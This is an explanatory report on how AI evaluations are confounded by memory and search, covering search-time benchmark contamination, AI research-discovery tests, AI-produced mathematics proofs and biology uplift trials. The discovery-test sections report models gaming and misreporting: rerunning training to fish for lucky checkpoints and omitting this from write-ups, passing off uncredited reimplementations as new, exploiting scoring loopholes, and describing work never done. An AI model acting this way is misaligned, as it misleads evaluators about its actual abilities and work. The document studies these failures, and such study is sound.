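A search engine gives a model access to far more information than a prompt or a set of notes, and it can raise scores considerably. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of very difficult questions written by experts, the 2025 model Grok 4 scored 25.4% without web access and 38.6% with it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures and reports its own, more detailed comparison using medical questions.

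They tested Tongyi Deep Research, an openly available agent from Alibaba that searches the web, reads pages and reasons about them over many turns. They ran it with search on and off, and also tested the ordinary language model it was built from. The last column gives the share of questions for which the agent retrieved a page containing both the question and its answer.

| Benchmark | Original model | Agent, search off | Agent, search on | Answer found online |
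|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 83.6% | 89.0% | 91.3% | 2.7% |
| MedMCQA | 70.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% | 24.3% |
| MMLU (medical) | 89.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 7.7% |
| MedXpertQA | 21.8% | 28.5% | 40.6% | 0.9% |
| HLE (149 questions) | 12.8% | 15.4% | 24.8% | 2.0% |
| Medbullets | 67.5% | 73.2% | 76.2% | 3.0% |

Comparing the agent only with the original model would overstate the benefit of search. On MedQA, the agent beat the original model by 7.7 percentage points, but 5.4 points of that gain remained with search off, so they came from the extra training that turned the model into an agent. On MedMCQA, nearly all of the gain disappeared without search.

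An agent trained to look things up may be worse at answering from memory than the same model would have been with different training. Its score with search switched off is then a poor guide to what it knows, and the gain from search looks larger than it should.

Looking things up can also help with questions that require more than recall. On MedXpertQA, a hard benchmark, the agent improved by about 12 points even though its searches almost never turned up the original question and answer. It must have found other useful information, such as a description of a disease or a treatment guideline, and applied it to the case. This combines retrieved knowledge with skill, much like the half-life test with the half-lives supplied.

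### When the search finds the answer key

Researchers use the term "search-time contamination" for cases where an agent searches for information during a test and finds the test itself. Unlike training-data contamination, it can affect a model that was not trained on the questions, and it can begin the day someone posts the answers.

In *Search-Time Data Contamination* (August 2025), Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI looked for cases where agents had found copies of three benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share models and datasets. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its correct answers. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%, which is less than half a percentage point over the whole benchmark. Blocking Hugging Face did not stop every leak, because other websites also had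 copies.

Checking web addresses is also a crude way to detect a leak. It misses answers posted on a forum, and it counts a visit to a dataset's page even if the answers are not on it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish three levels:

- A search returns an address connected with a benchmark, such as a dataset's page or an exam website.
- The agent retrieves the wording or source of the question, but not the answer.
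- The agent retrieves the question together with its answer.

A language model detected the most serious kind by reading what the agent had retrieved. On one benchmark, it caught 83.3% of the cases people had identified and raised no false alarms, so the true numbers are probably a little higher than those in the table.

Finding the answer had a strong effect. In one case, the agent was reasoning about a medical question when it found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help website. It then dropped its own reasoning and adopted that answer. On MedQA, MedMCQA and the medical part of MMLU, Tongyi got more than 95% of the questions right when it had found the answer. On the harder MedXpertQA, it got about 73% of such questions right, still far above its 40.6% on the whole benchmark.

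The effect on the overall score varies much more. Search helped Tongyi answer about 311 more of the 2,089 MedMCQA questions correctly, and it found leaked answers to 507 of the 2,089. If it would have got 72.5% of those 507 right without search, the same rate as on the whole benchmark, then the leaks added about 117 correct answers, more than a third of the gain. Tongyi might have got some of those 117 right by searching even without the leaks. On MedXpertQA, search added about 298 correct answers, but Tongyi found leaked answers to only 23 questions, so leaks can explain very little of that gain.

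The study's main estimate is that contamination inflated HLE scores by up to 4%. That figure matches the difference between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 for which no benchmark-related address turned up (20.8%). This difference is weak evidence of inflation because, with only 77 questions, the lower score has a standard error of nearly five points. The agent also found the answers to only three of the 149 questions, which can't have raised its score by more than two points.

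Comparing the two groups also assumes that their questions were equally hard. Results on other benchmarks cast doubt on this. On MedQA, the agent did worse when a benchmark-related address appeared (88.0%) than when none did (92.8%), though the address should have helped if anything. An agent probably searches longer on harder questions, and longer searches have more chances to return such an address. A fairer comparison would run the same questions twice, once with the leaked pages available and once with them removed.

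The rate of search-time contamination on a benchmark depends on the agent being tested. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page containing the question and its answer for 60% of a sample of 100 MedQA questions. Tongyi did so for 2.7% of the full set. A more thorough agent may have a higher rate because it is better at searching.

It is also easy to overcount leaked questions, because a page can contain the answer without containing the question. Reddy and Karmakar entered the beginnings of 513 MMLU questions into a search engine and found the correct answer in the top five results for 25.3% of them. When they also required a substantial overlap with the wording of the question, the share fell to 13.8%. A page about Mongolia will mention Ulaanbaatar whether or not anyone has written a test question about the country's capital, and finding the answer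 there is a normal use of search.

### What an open-book score measures

An agent with a search engine can succeed either by finding the answer or by managing without it. Let f be the probability that it finds a useful page, u the probability that it answers correctly when it has one, and r the probability that it answers correctly when it doesn't. Then:

open-book score = f × u + (1 − f) × r

Suppose Agent A finds a useful page for 80% of questions and answers 90% of those correctly, but gets only 10% right when it finds no page. It scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, or 74%. Agent B finds a useful page for only half of the questions and also answers 90% of those correctly, but it gets 58% right without one, so it scores 74% too. On questions that no page can help with, A would score 10% and B 58%.

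Some people would still regard 0.74 as the right number. Doctors use reference books, and a hospital that buys an agent will let it search. A closed-book test would penalise A for failing to store facts that it can find in seconds. Epoch AI follows similar reasoning with EBR-bench. The auditors suggested using the same compaction method for every model, but Epoch kept each company's own because that is what people are likely to use in practice. On this view, evaluations should test the system with its tools, and the source of a correct answer doesn't matter.

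Wang, Zhang and colleagues are more concerned that looking up answers hides how well a model reasons. B is the better choice for investigating a fault that no engineer has written about, but the open-book score doesn't show this. The score also depends on what is online. A new page can raise A's score without any change to A, so scores from different months may not be comparable.

Even someone who cares only about the whole system has no reason to reward it for finding the benchmark's answers, because it won't have an answer key when it handles real patients. Removing pages that contain those answers makes the score a better guide to both the system and the model. The two views conflict more over legitimate sources, such as a treatment guideline. A buyer whose work consists mostly of questions that someone has already answered should keep these sources in the test, while one who expects many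 new problems also needs an estimate of r.

Switching search off gives only an approximate estimate of r, because the questions for which an agent finds nothing useful are often obscure, and a model without search is likely to do worse on them than on the average question. Search can also confirm something the model already knows. The subtitle of *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a benchmark for search agents, raises the possibility that such agents are "just verifying what they already know". If so, a correct answer after a search would be weak evidence of the agent's ability to find things out.

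A record of every search, page and intermediate answer helps with both problems. The tester can see whether the agent had settled on an answer before it searched, and can compare its accuracy on questions where it found a useful page with its accuracy on the rest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend giving auditors access to such records, running tests in isolated environments and keeping some questions private. The developer of a commercial agent usually controls the record. Outsiders can still give the agent a fixed collection of documents to search, with the benchmark's pages left out, and remove the useful documents one at a time to see which answers depended on them.

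## Attempts at discovery as a test

A tester can rule out both recall and lookup by setting a problem that nobody has solved, or by turning off web access and setting one that people solved only after the model's training ended. A model that succeeds must have worked out the answer. The tester doesn't need to see the training text or disguise a familiar question.

If people have already solved a problem, the tester knows it can be solved and can compare the model's result with theirs. If no one has solved it, a failure may mean only that the problem is too hard for everyone, but a success is valuable in itself. In either case, the model can draw on methods it has memorized.

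### One training method, three states of knowledge

Epoch AI built a test called InnovationEval around a problem that people had recently solved. As Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, explain, a model has to invent a post-training technique that beats a strong existing one. The human result for comparison is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a paper of January 2026, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The score is the share of SDPO's improvement that the new technique achieves:

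share of gain = (new technique − existing technique) / (SDPO − existing technique)

Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 3,000 GPU-hours each (a GPU is a chip used for training) and no internet access. Neither had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, though Sol seems to have copied it from earlier methods. It also made training much slower, which doesn't show up when techniques are compared after the same number of training steps. When Epoch compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the gains that the task allowed, Sol's share fell to 15%. Epoch puts Fable 5's share at 2%, and Owen and Bye describe its technique as no improvement.

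Before Epoch finished its write-up, developers released newer models whose training text probably included the SDPO paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, based its technique on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its write-up, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad results, and presented a change that contributed little to its score as its main novelty. In a separate experiment, Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper.

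| Model | What it knew about SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Nothing | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjustment |
| Fable 5 | Nothing | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Had probably memorised it | Better than Fable 5.1, but short of SDPO |
| Fable 5.1 | Had probably memorised it | Short of SDPO |
| Fable 5 | Had the paper in its prompt | Short of SDPO |

The cleanest comparison is between Fable 5 with and without the paper, because the weights are the same. Any difference must come from being told the idea, much as printing the half-life in a question isolates the effect of knowing it. If Fable 5 still falls short when it has the paper, the cause must be difficulty in carrying out the idea, which involves writing the code, choosing the settings and working out why a run has failed. Owen and Bye conclude that executing ideas is still a bottleneck, as is having them.

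Comparing Sol with Astra is less informative because Astra knew about SDPO and is also a newer, generally stronger model, and either could explain its higher score. Owen and Bye attribute the score mostly to memory. If nobody had noticed Astra's search for "SDPO", its score would have looked like progress in inventing new methods. A rediscovery task goes out of date once developers train on text that contains the solution, so Epoch will need new papers for new models.

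The models' own accounts were unreliable. Sol and Fable 5 both reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the random variation between them. The best of ten such runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the technique does nothing. In its working, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but in its write-up it mentioned them only in passing. Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. Both models also described their mechanisms at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work those mechanisms came from. A tester who relied on these write-ups would have credited both models with a discovery.

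Similar problems turned up in other sciences. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), scientists at US national laboratories proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own research and listed the conditions a good follow-up paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records.

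### A contest with a clear target

Fable 5 did far better in a contest to speed up training. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a task called the nanoGPT optimizer speedrun. An optimizer is the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. The aim is to train a small language model (124 million weights) to a fixed loss in as few steps as possible. The agents started from a method that took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. They knew a better method existed, but they had no internet access and had to find the improvements themselves.

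Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, closing 81.7% of the gap to the human record (564 of 690 steps). Opus 5 closed 53.6% and GPT-5.6 Sol 35.9%. These are each model's best results, because Prime Intellect ran most models at least three times and continued the most promising run. Fable 5's run lasted 8.7 days on eight GPUs, or about 1,700 GPU-hours, so a larger compute allowance does not explain why it did better here than on InnovationEval.

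A more likely explanation is that known ideas were enough. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new method in any run, and the successful ingredients all resembled published ones. Almost every model came up with the same good ideas, but the models differed in how well they tested them. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because bugs in its own code made it look bad. Fable 5 began testing pairs of changes that each made training worse alone but helped when combined. The contest therefore works somewhat like an experiment in which every participant has similar stored knowledge, so the scores mainly reflect skill at experimenting. The match in knowledge is imperfect, since one model may have remembered better settings than another.

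The contest included a small test of discovery. Training results vary with the random starting point, and Prime Intellect gave the agents an estimate of this variation that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agent measured the variation itself. In 42, it also found that repeating a training run from the same starting point gives a slightly different result, because GPUs don't perform every calculation in exactly the same order. Prime Intellect had deliberately left this effect out of the instructions. The agents may have read about it in their own training, but they still had to find out how large it was here. Those that did could compare two methods from the same starting point and detect smaller improvements with the same amount of compute.

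### How often the solutions are new

A high score on a research task doesn't show whether the solution is original. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Final Scores*, tested seven models on 36 tasks, such as making code run faster and improving small models. They kept each model's best of three attempts at each task and sorted the resulting 252 solutions by type. The largest group, 44.0%, added several established techniques to a standard approach. Only three solutions (1.2%) counted as novel, while 16 (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the scoring.

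Even the novel solutions used familiar components. To predict the next frame of a video, for example, Kimi-K2.7-Code estimated how each part of the picture was moving and shifted it accordingly. Li and colleagues regard this as a new way to approach the task rather than a new technique. None of the three novel solutions came from the two highest-scoring models, so a model's score did not reliably indicate its originality.

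Three may be an undercount. Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the solutions, and people reviewed only those it labelled novel, so they could remove solutions from that group but not add any that Opus had missed.

A low rate of novelty is also hard to interpret without knowing how often people would have produced something new. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) provides that comparison by setting the same eight machine-learning problems to 20 models and to 24 experts with experience at organisations such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate AI agent wrote and ran all the code, so that programming ability would not affect the results, and the person or model being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted their results.

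Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature and assign one of four labels to each. "Tuned" solutions followed an existing recipe, "composed" ones combined published components, "modified" ones changed the structure of at least one component, and "invented" ones contained a component not found in the literature. No submission from the models or the experts was "invented". Of the experts' submissions, 20% were tuned, 72% composed and 8% modified.

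The lack of inventions on these tasks therefore doesn't distinguish models from people. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less computing than the experts to reach a given score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Most research consists of recombining known methods, and doing it well takes skill. But eight tasks that each allow 40 hours on one GPU may offer few chances to invent anything, so the result is weak evidence about whether models or people would be more inventive on a longer project.

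### Questions without a score

In each of these contests, the model had a number to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent without one in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, then asked those papers' authors to review what it wrote. The agent could search the web, but the answers weren't online. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus GPUs for experiments.

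One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how far developers can control them. The other was how to detect that the input to a certain kind of model for tabular data had changed in character since training. The human authors gave the agent's papers scores of 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

The reviews and records suggest where the agent went wrong. It did the engineering almost entirely unaided, including repairing faulty GPU environments and running hundreds of experiments. Its literature reviews impressed the human authors, and its first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. But it rejected these ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. On the persona question, it had planned to explore three methods over 36 to 48 hours but settled on one after five hours. Automatic reviewers repeatedly marked its drafts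 as not good enough and identified many of the flaws the human authors later raised. It mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims, and it finished with more than half its model budget unspent.

The agent knew the field well enough to start in a sensible place and had the relevant criticisms in front of it, but it failed to judge which were serious enough to require starting again. Lack of knowledge is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of its failure. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call the failure a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to get locked into early conclusions.

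The study covered only two questions, too few for a reliable success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. A software fault also forced the agent to restart from a short summary of its work 14 times on one question and five times on the other. However, a rerun of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced many of the same failures. Sol spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for developing the best one. Unlike in InnovationEval, the agents didn't inflate their results, and they dropped attractive claims that their experiments contradicted.

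Opus 4.8 did much better when it had a measurable target. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, agents built on the same model looked for training methods to reduce faults such as deception, as measured by public benchmarks. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. These methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had not trained against. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't improve their results. The two studies differ in many ways, but together they suggest that Opus 4.8 was better at improving a measurable result than at deciding what would count as a good one.

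### Solutions that were already in the library

A math problem labeled "open" may already have been solved. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, objected because the site marked a problem as open if he didn't personally know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that contained the solutions. The executive deleted the announcement.

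Finding these papers was useful to mathematicians. An old proof may use different notation or appear as a side remark in a paper on another subject, so recognising it takes some mathematical skill. But GPT-5 was retrieving existing knowledge, and finding the proofs was no evidence that it could have produced them.

Proof-checking software doesn't prevent this mistake. Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics, lets a computer check every step of a proof, but a proof copied from an old journal would pass too. To establish that a result is new, someone has to search the literature, and no search can rule out an overlooked paper. The risk is smaller for famous problems, because specialists have been looking for solutions for decades and would probably have recognised one. But obscure problems are more numerous, which makes it possible to estimate how often a model succeeds.

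### The proofs of 2026

In 2026, models proved results that nobody had proved before. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

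The number of attempts matters as much as the number of successes. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them. That would be a low score on an exam, but every success was on a problem with no known answer to recite.

Later in the year, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by an internal Claude model that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are rules that move the points of a space around while respecting addition and scaling. In ordinary finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator maps some line through the origin into itself. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether something similar holds in Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space that still has lengths and angles. More exactly, does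 every bounded operator on a separable complex Hilbert space of infinite dimension map some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero point and the whole space? Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers, as the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026) recounts in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*

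Claude showed a kind of skill that no exam score can establish. The evidence that it did not recall a stored answer is about as strong as such evidence can be, because the problem was famous and specialists had worked on it for decades without finding an answer, though many of them had expected or hoped for one.

Claude may still have relied heavily on stored methods. In the 1970s and 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed operators with no invariant subspace on other infinite-dimensional spaces, which lack the geometry of Hilbert space. A model could have learned their techniques from papers and textbooks in training, much as Ruis and colleagues found that models learn to calculate slopes from worked examples. Human mathematicians also build on earlier constructions, so this doesn't make the result any less of a discovery. But the proof is not evidence of how well Claude would do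 in a field with no such literature. Specialists could label new proofs as Jaffe and Sherburn did and count how many combine known techniques and how many introduce a new one.

It is also hard to say how much AI has sped up mathematics as a whole. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) counted three problems from well-known lists that AI had helped to solve by August, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when one polynomial mapping can be reversed by another. METR considers this weak evidence of acceleration because the lists are short. Erdős problems do seem to be getting solved much faster, but METR notes that it is hard to build a reliable historical record for comparison.

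### Why mathematics and machine learning give different verdicts

Mathematical proofs are easier to check than machine-learning results. A computer can often check whether a proof is valid without running an experiment, so a model can try many arguments and discard the ones that fail. In machine learning, a good result may be due to luck, and finding out takes more GPU time. Sol and Fable 5 could therefore make useless changes look like progress.

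Jaffe and Sherburn tested how much a clear measure of success helps. In a version of four of their tasks, they told the model that a hidden test would score its work but not how. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency relative to the experts fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. The comparison is unfair to the models because the experts could see the scoring, and with four tasks neither fall is statistically significant. Kapoor and Narayanan, who co-authored the study of two unpublished questions, discuss it in the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They also expect rapid progress where success is easy to verify, such as in making AI systems faster, but regard open-ended research as an unresolved bottleneck. The share of AI research in each group matters for the safety thresholds that some companies have set for automated research.

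Mathematics and machine learning also depend on knowledge in different ways. The definitions in a mathematical problem already determine the answer, so a model with enough skill could find it by reasoning alone. A researcher can't reliably predict that way how a new training technique will behave on a large network, because that depends on facts nobody has recorded yet. The researcher has to obtain those facts by experiment, and a weak result may reflect poor experiments as much as poor reasoning.

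Part of the contrast may simply come from how many problems each test included. OpenAI's model succeeded on about 9% of its problems and produced hundreds of results. InnovationEval set one problem and Kirgis and colleagues set two. If a model had the same 9% chance of success on each of those three, it would fail all of them about 75% of the time:

0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91 ≈ 0.75

The problems aren't equally hard and the models were different, so this is only a rough guide, but three failures are too few to show that models are worse at machine learning than at mathematics. At a 9% success rate, a tester would need about 32 research questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. Each question would require an unpublished answer, days of GPU time, and an expert willing to read the result closely.

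## Trials of whether a model's knowledge helps people

A model can change what people are able to do without discovering anything new. If it has learned the material in specialist textbooks and can explain it clearly, someone without training may manage work that used to require an expert.

Biological weapons are the hard case, because here stored knowledge may itself be the danger. A buyer who wants a model for new problems has good reason to discount answers it has merely recalled. People who assess biological risk can't do that, since a model that only recites published methods may still tell a novice something they could not have found or understood alone. Such a model would need no new general skill. (Memorised answers to the test itself still distort the result, because a real user would ask other questions.)

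Researchers call this effect uplift, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes as a change in human performance attributable to access to AI. To measure it, they have to compare people who have a model with people who don't. These comparisons are slow, so developers have relied mostly on written tests.

### Written tests of hazardous knowledge

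*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early public test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), with 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) describes a slightly smaller version, with about 3,670. Publishing questions about weapons themselves would have spread dangerous information, so experts wrote questions on neighbouring topics and removed any they considered sensitive. The researchers also tested two models on 122 biology questions they had held back. Both models scored about as well on these as on the public questions, which suggests that the proxy works reasonably well.

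Li and colleagues also used WMDP to test unlearning, which means editing a trained model to remove its knowledge of a subject. The result was similar to that of filtering hazardous text from the training data. One small model's biology score fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to chance, while its score on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

They cautioned that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help with a weapon, but one with a high score isn't necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working sequence of steps. The test is therefore most useful when models do badly on it. Even a middling score may reflect little knowledge of biology, because models could guess the answers to some of WMDP's biology questions from the options, and O'Brien and colleagues had to filter those questions out.

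The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from 2025, is closer to laboratory work. Its questions cover practical problems, such as why an experiment has failed, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. A typical question lists four to ten statements, and an answer is correct only if it identifies every true one, so random guessing scores about 6% at best. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of the 279 questions require images, and experts scored 21.1% on the rest. The experts could use any resource except language models and colleagues.

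OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists tested on questions in their own specialties, according to an essay by one of the researchers behind a later laboratory trial (METR, 2026). Limiting the questions to each expert's specialty is sensible because a model that has read widely would otherwise win on breadth alone. According to the essay, when models did worse than experts on such tests, companies could use the results to help rule out danger. Now that models beat experts on most of these tests, written scores can no longer help rule it out.

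### Novices at a computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave 57 novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, including the VCT, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. ("In silico" means on a computer.) One group could search the web but not use language models. The other could use o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 and several other models.

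With models, accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper's summary describes this as "4.16× more accurate", with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but 4.16 is a ratio of odds. The odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

0.05 / 0.95 × 4.16 ≈ 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 ≈ 18%

The ratio between the two accuracies is therefore about three and a half, which is still large.

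Novices scored 5.1% on the VCT with the web alone, little better than guessing, and 27.7% with models. Experts scored 22.2%. But only ten people did the written tests, alternating between working with and without models. The other 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, typically did one coding task each. The result is convincing for these participants, but ten people are too few to show how much novices in general would vary.

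The best model working alone usually did better than novices who could consult several models. On a molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices 25.3%. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, on which the assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model 21.1%. A few participants found questions from that exam posted online, which may have raised the novices' score.

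Models gave no advantage on one long virology task, where the web-only group scored 58.2% and the group with models 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both groups had received the published paper on which the task was based. Zhang and colleagues think this meant participants only had to read the right source, not find it. If so, models were little help because both groups already had the knowledge the models could supply. The comparison is flawed because the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to answer.

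### Novices in a laboratory

Most earlier trials were small or stopped at written plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 exercise with 15 teams and an Anthropic trial with 30 experts, neither of which found significant uplift. A later trial reported that Claude Opus 4 improved results 2.53-fold and Claude Sonnet 4 improved them 1.70-fold. The two earlier laboratory trials in the list had eight and ten participants.

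*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial so far. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without language models and 77 to use the internet plus models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions, a goal for each task and no instructions. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

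The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models either seriously hindering people or considerably helping them. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with models and 12% without. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

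Other measures favour the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the early ones. Hong and colleagues also pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62). A modest benefit is the most likely interpretation, and a very large one is improbable.

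The two 2026 trials used models of about the same age, so model age doesn't explain why uplift was so much greater for computer-based work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review comparing the results, suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. The participants, tasks and measures all differed, but the contrast is so large that a high VCT score seems a poor guide to how much a model would help a novice in the laboratory.

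### Know-how that is hard to write down

A common explanation is tacit knowledge, meaning know-how that is hard to write down or teach in words. A cook who can tell by touch that dough is ready has it, and so does a technician who can see that cells are unhealthy. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) distinguishes between muscle memory, expert judgement that could be written down but rarely is, and know-how spread across a team. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate procedures require. Like Ryle's chess player, a novice may be told every correct maxim and still be unable to apply it.

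The laboratory trial offers some support for this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show a movement rather than describe it. The group without models therefore already had a good source of instruction. Revill and Jefferson argue that information technology has partly lowered the barrier of tacit knowledge. The more the internet has already lowered it, the less uplift a model can add.

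Jia and colleagues think people overrate the barrier because they lump easy skills together with hard ones. They estimate that a supervised beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days but needs years to learn to diagnose undocumented failures. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also warn that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier creates a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who taught himself difficult chemistry, though one case in chemistry is weak evidence about virology. The cell-growing results are better evidence that the barrier is overrated, because more than half of the novices without models succeeded at a task that researchers had expected to depend heavily on tacit knowledge.

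### Bad advice or clumsy hands

One of the core tasks began with choosing the right materials and method from the information supplied, which required no manual skill. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the correct materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, so most of the failures appeared to happen at the bench.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. Many of the 56 had requested several materials, of which the correct ones were only a part, and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. The success rate can be divided in the same way as the half-life scores:

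success = share with a workable plan × share of those who carried it out

| Analysis | Workable plan | Carried it out | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56 of 77 (73%) | 12 of 56 (21%) | 16% |
| Revised | 29 of 77 (38%) | 12 of 29 (41%) | 16% |

The revised version has the same overall success rate, but in it a wrong plan held back more people than poor technique did, and the models had often given incorrect advice. If better advice had given all 77 people a workable plan, and 41% had carried it out, the success rate would have been 41% instead of 16%. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who found a workable plan may also have been better at lab work. The figures also cover only the group with models, so they don't show whether that group's plans were worse than the internet group's.

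Novices have difficulty catching such errors. Experts wrote the VCT's questions in technical language and included the relevant details, but a beginner may not know which details matter or what to ask next. Overconfidence makes this worse. In the computer-based trial, participants who had access to models and reported being 100% confident averaged only about 45% accuracy. In the laboratory, 40% of those with access to models never uploaded a picture of their work. Heavier use of the models didn't predict success at growing cells, though people who were struggling may have asked for more help.

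### Newer models and automated laboratories

Some of these obstacles are shrinking. Most of the models in the laboratory trial, such as o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, were available from the start. GPT-5 became available about three-quarters of the way through, and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week. All are now more than a year old. If the trend on the Epoch Capabilities Index has held, leading models have gained about 20 points since the trial began, three times the gap between DeepSeek-V3 and R1. The index is only a rough guide to how well models give laboratory advice.

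Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes in the transcripts and handle poorly written prompts better. They expect that new trials could find greater uplift. This is plausible for failures that began with a bad plan, but good advice won't fix failures caused by poor manual skill.

Models are also getting better at the work that surrounds an experiment. Leading models match or exceed experts on *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on multi-step tasks that combine biology and software. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces a benchmark of 100 routine tasks with raw and often ambiguous experimental data. GPT-6 Astra does better on these tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can interpret a failed experiment could help with some of the judgement that novices lack, provided they show it the evidence.

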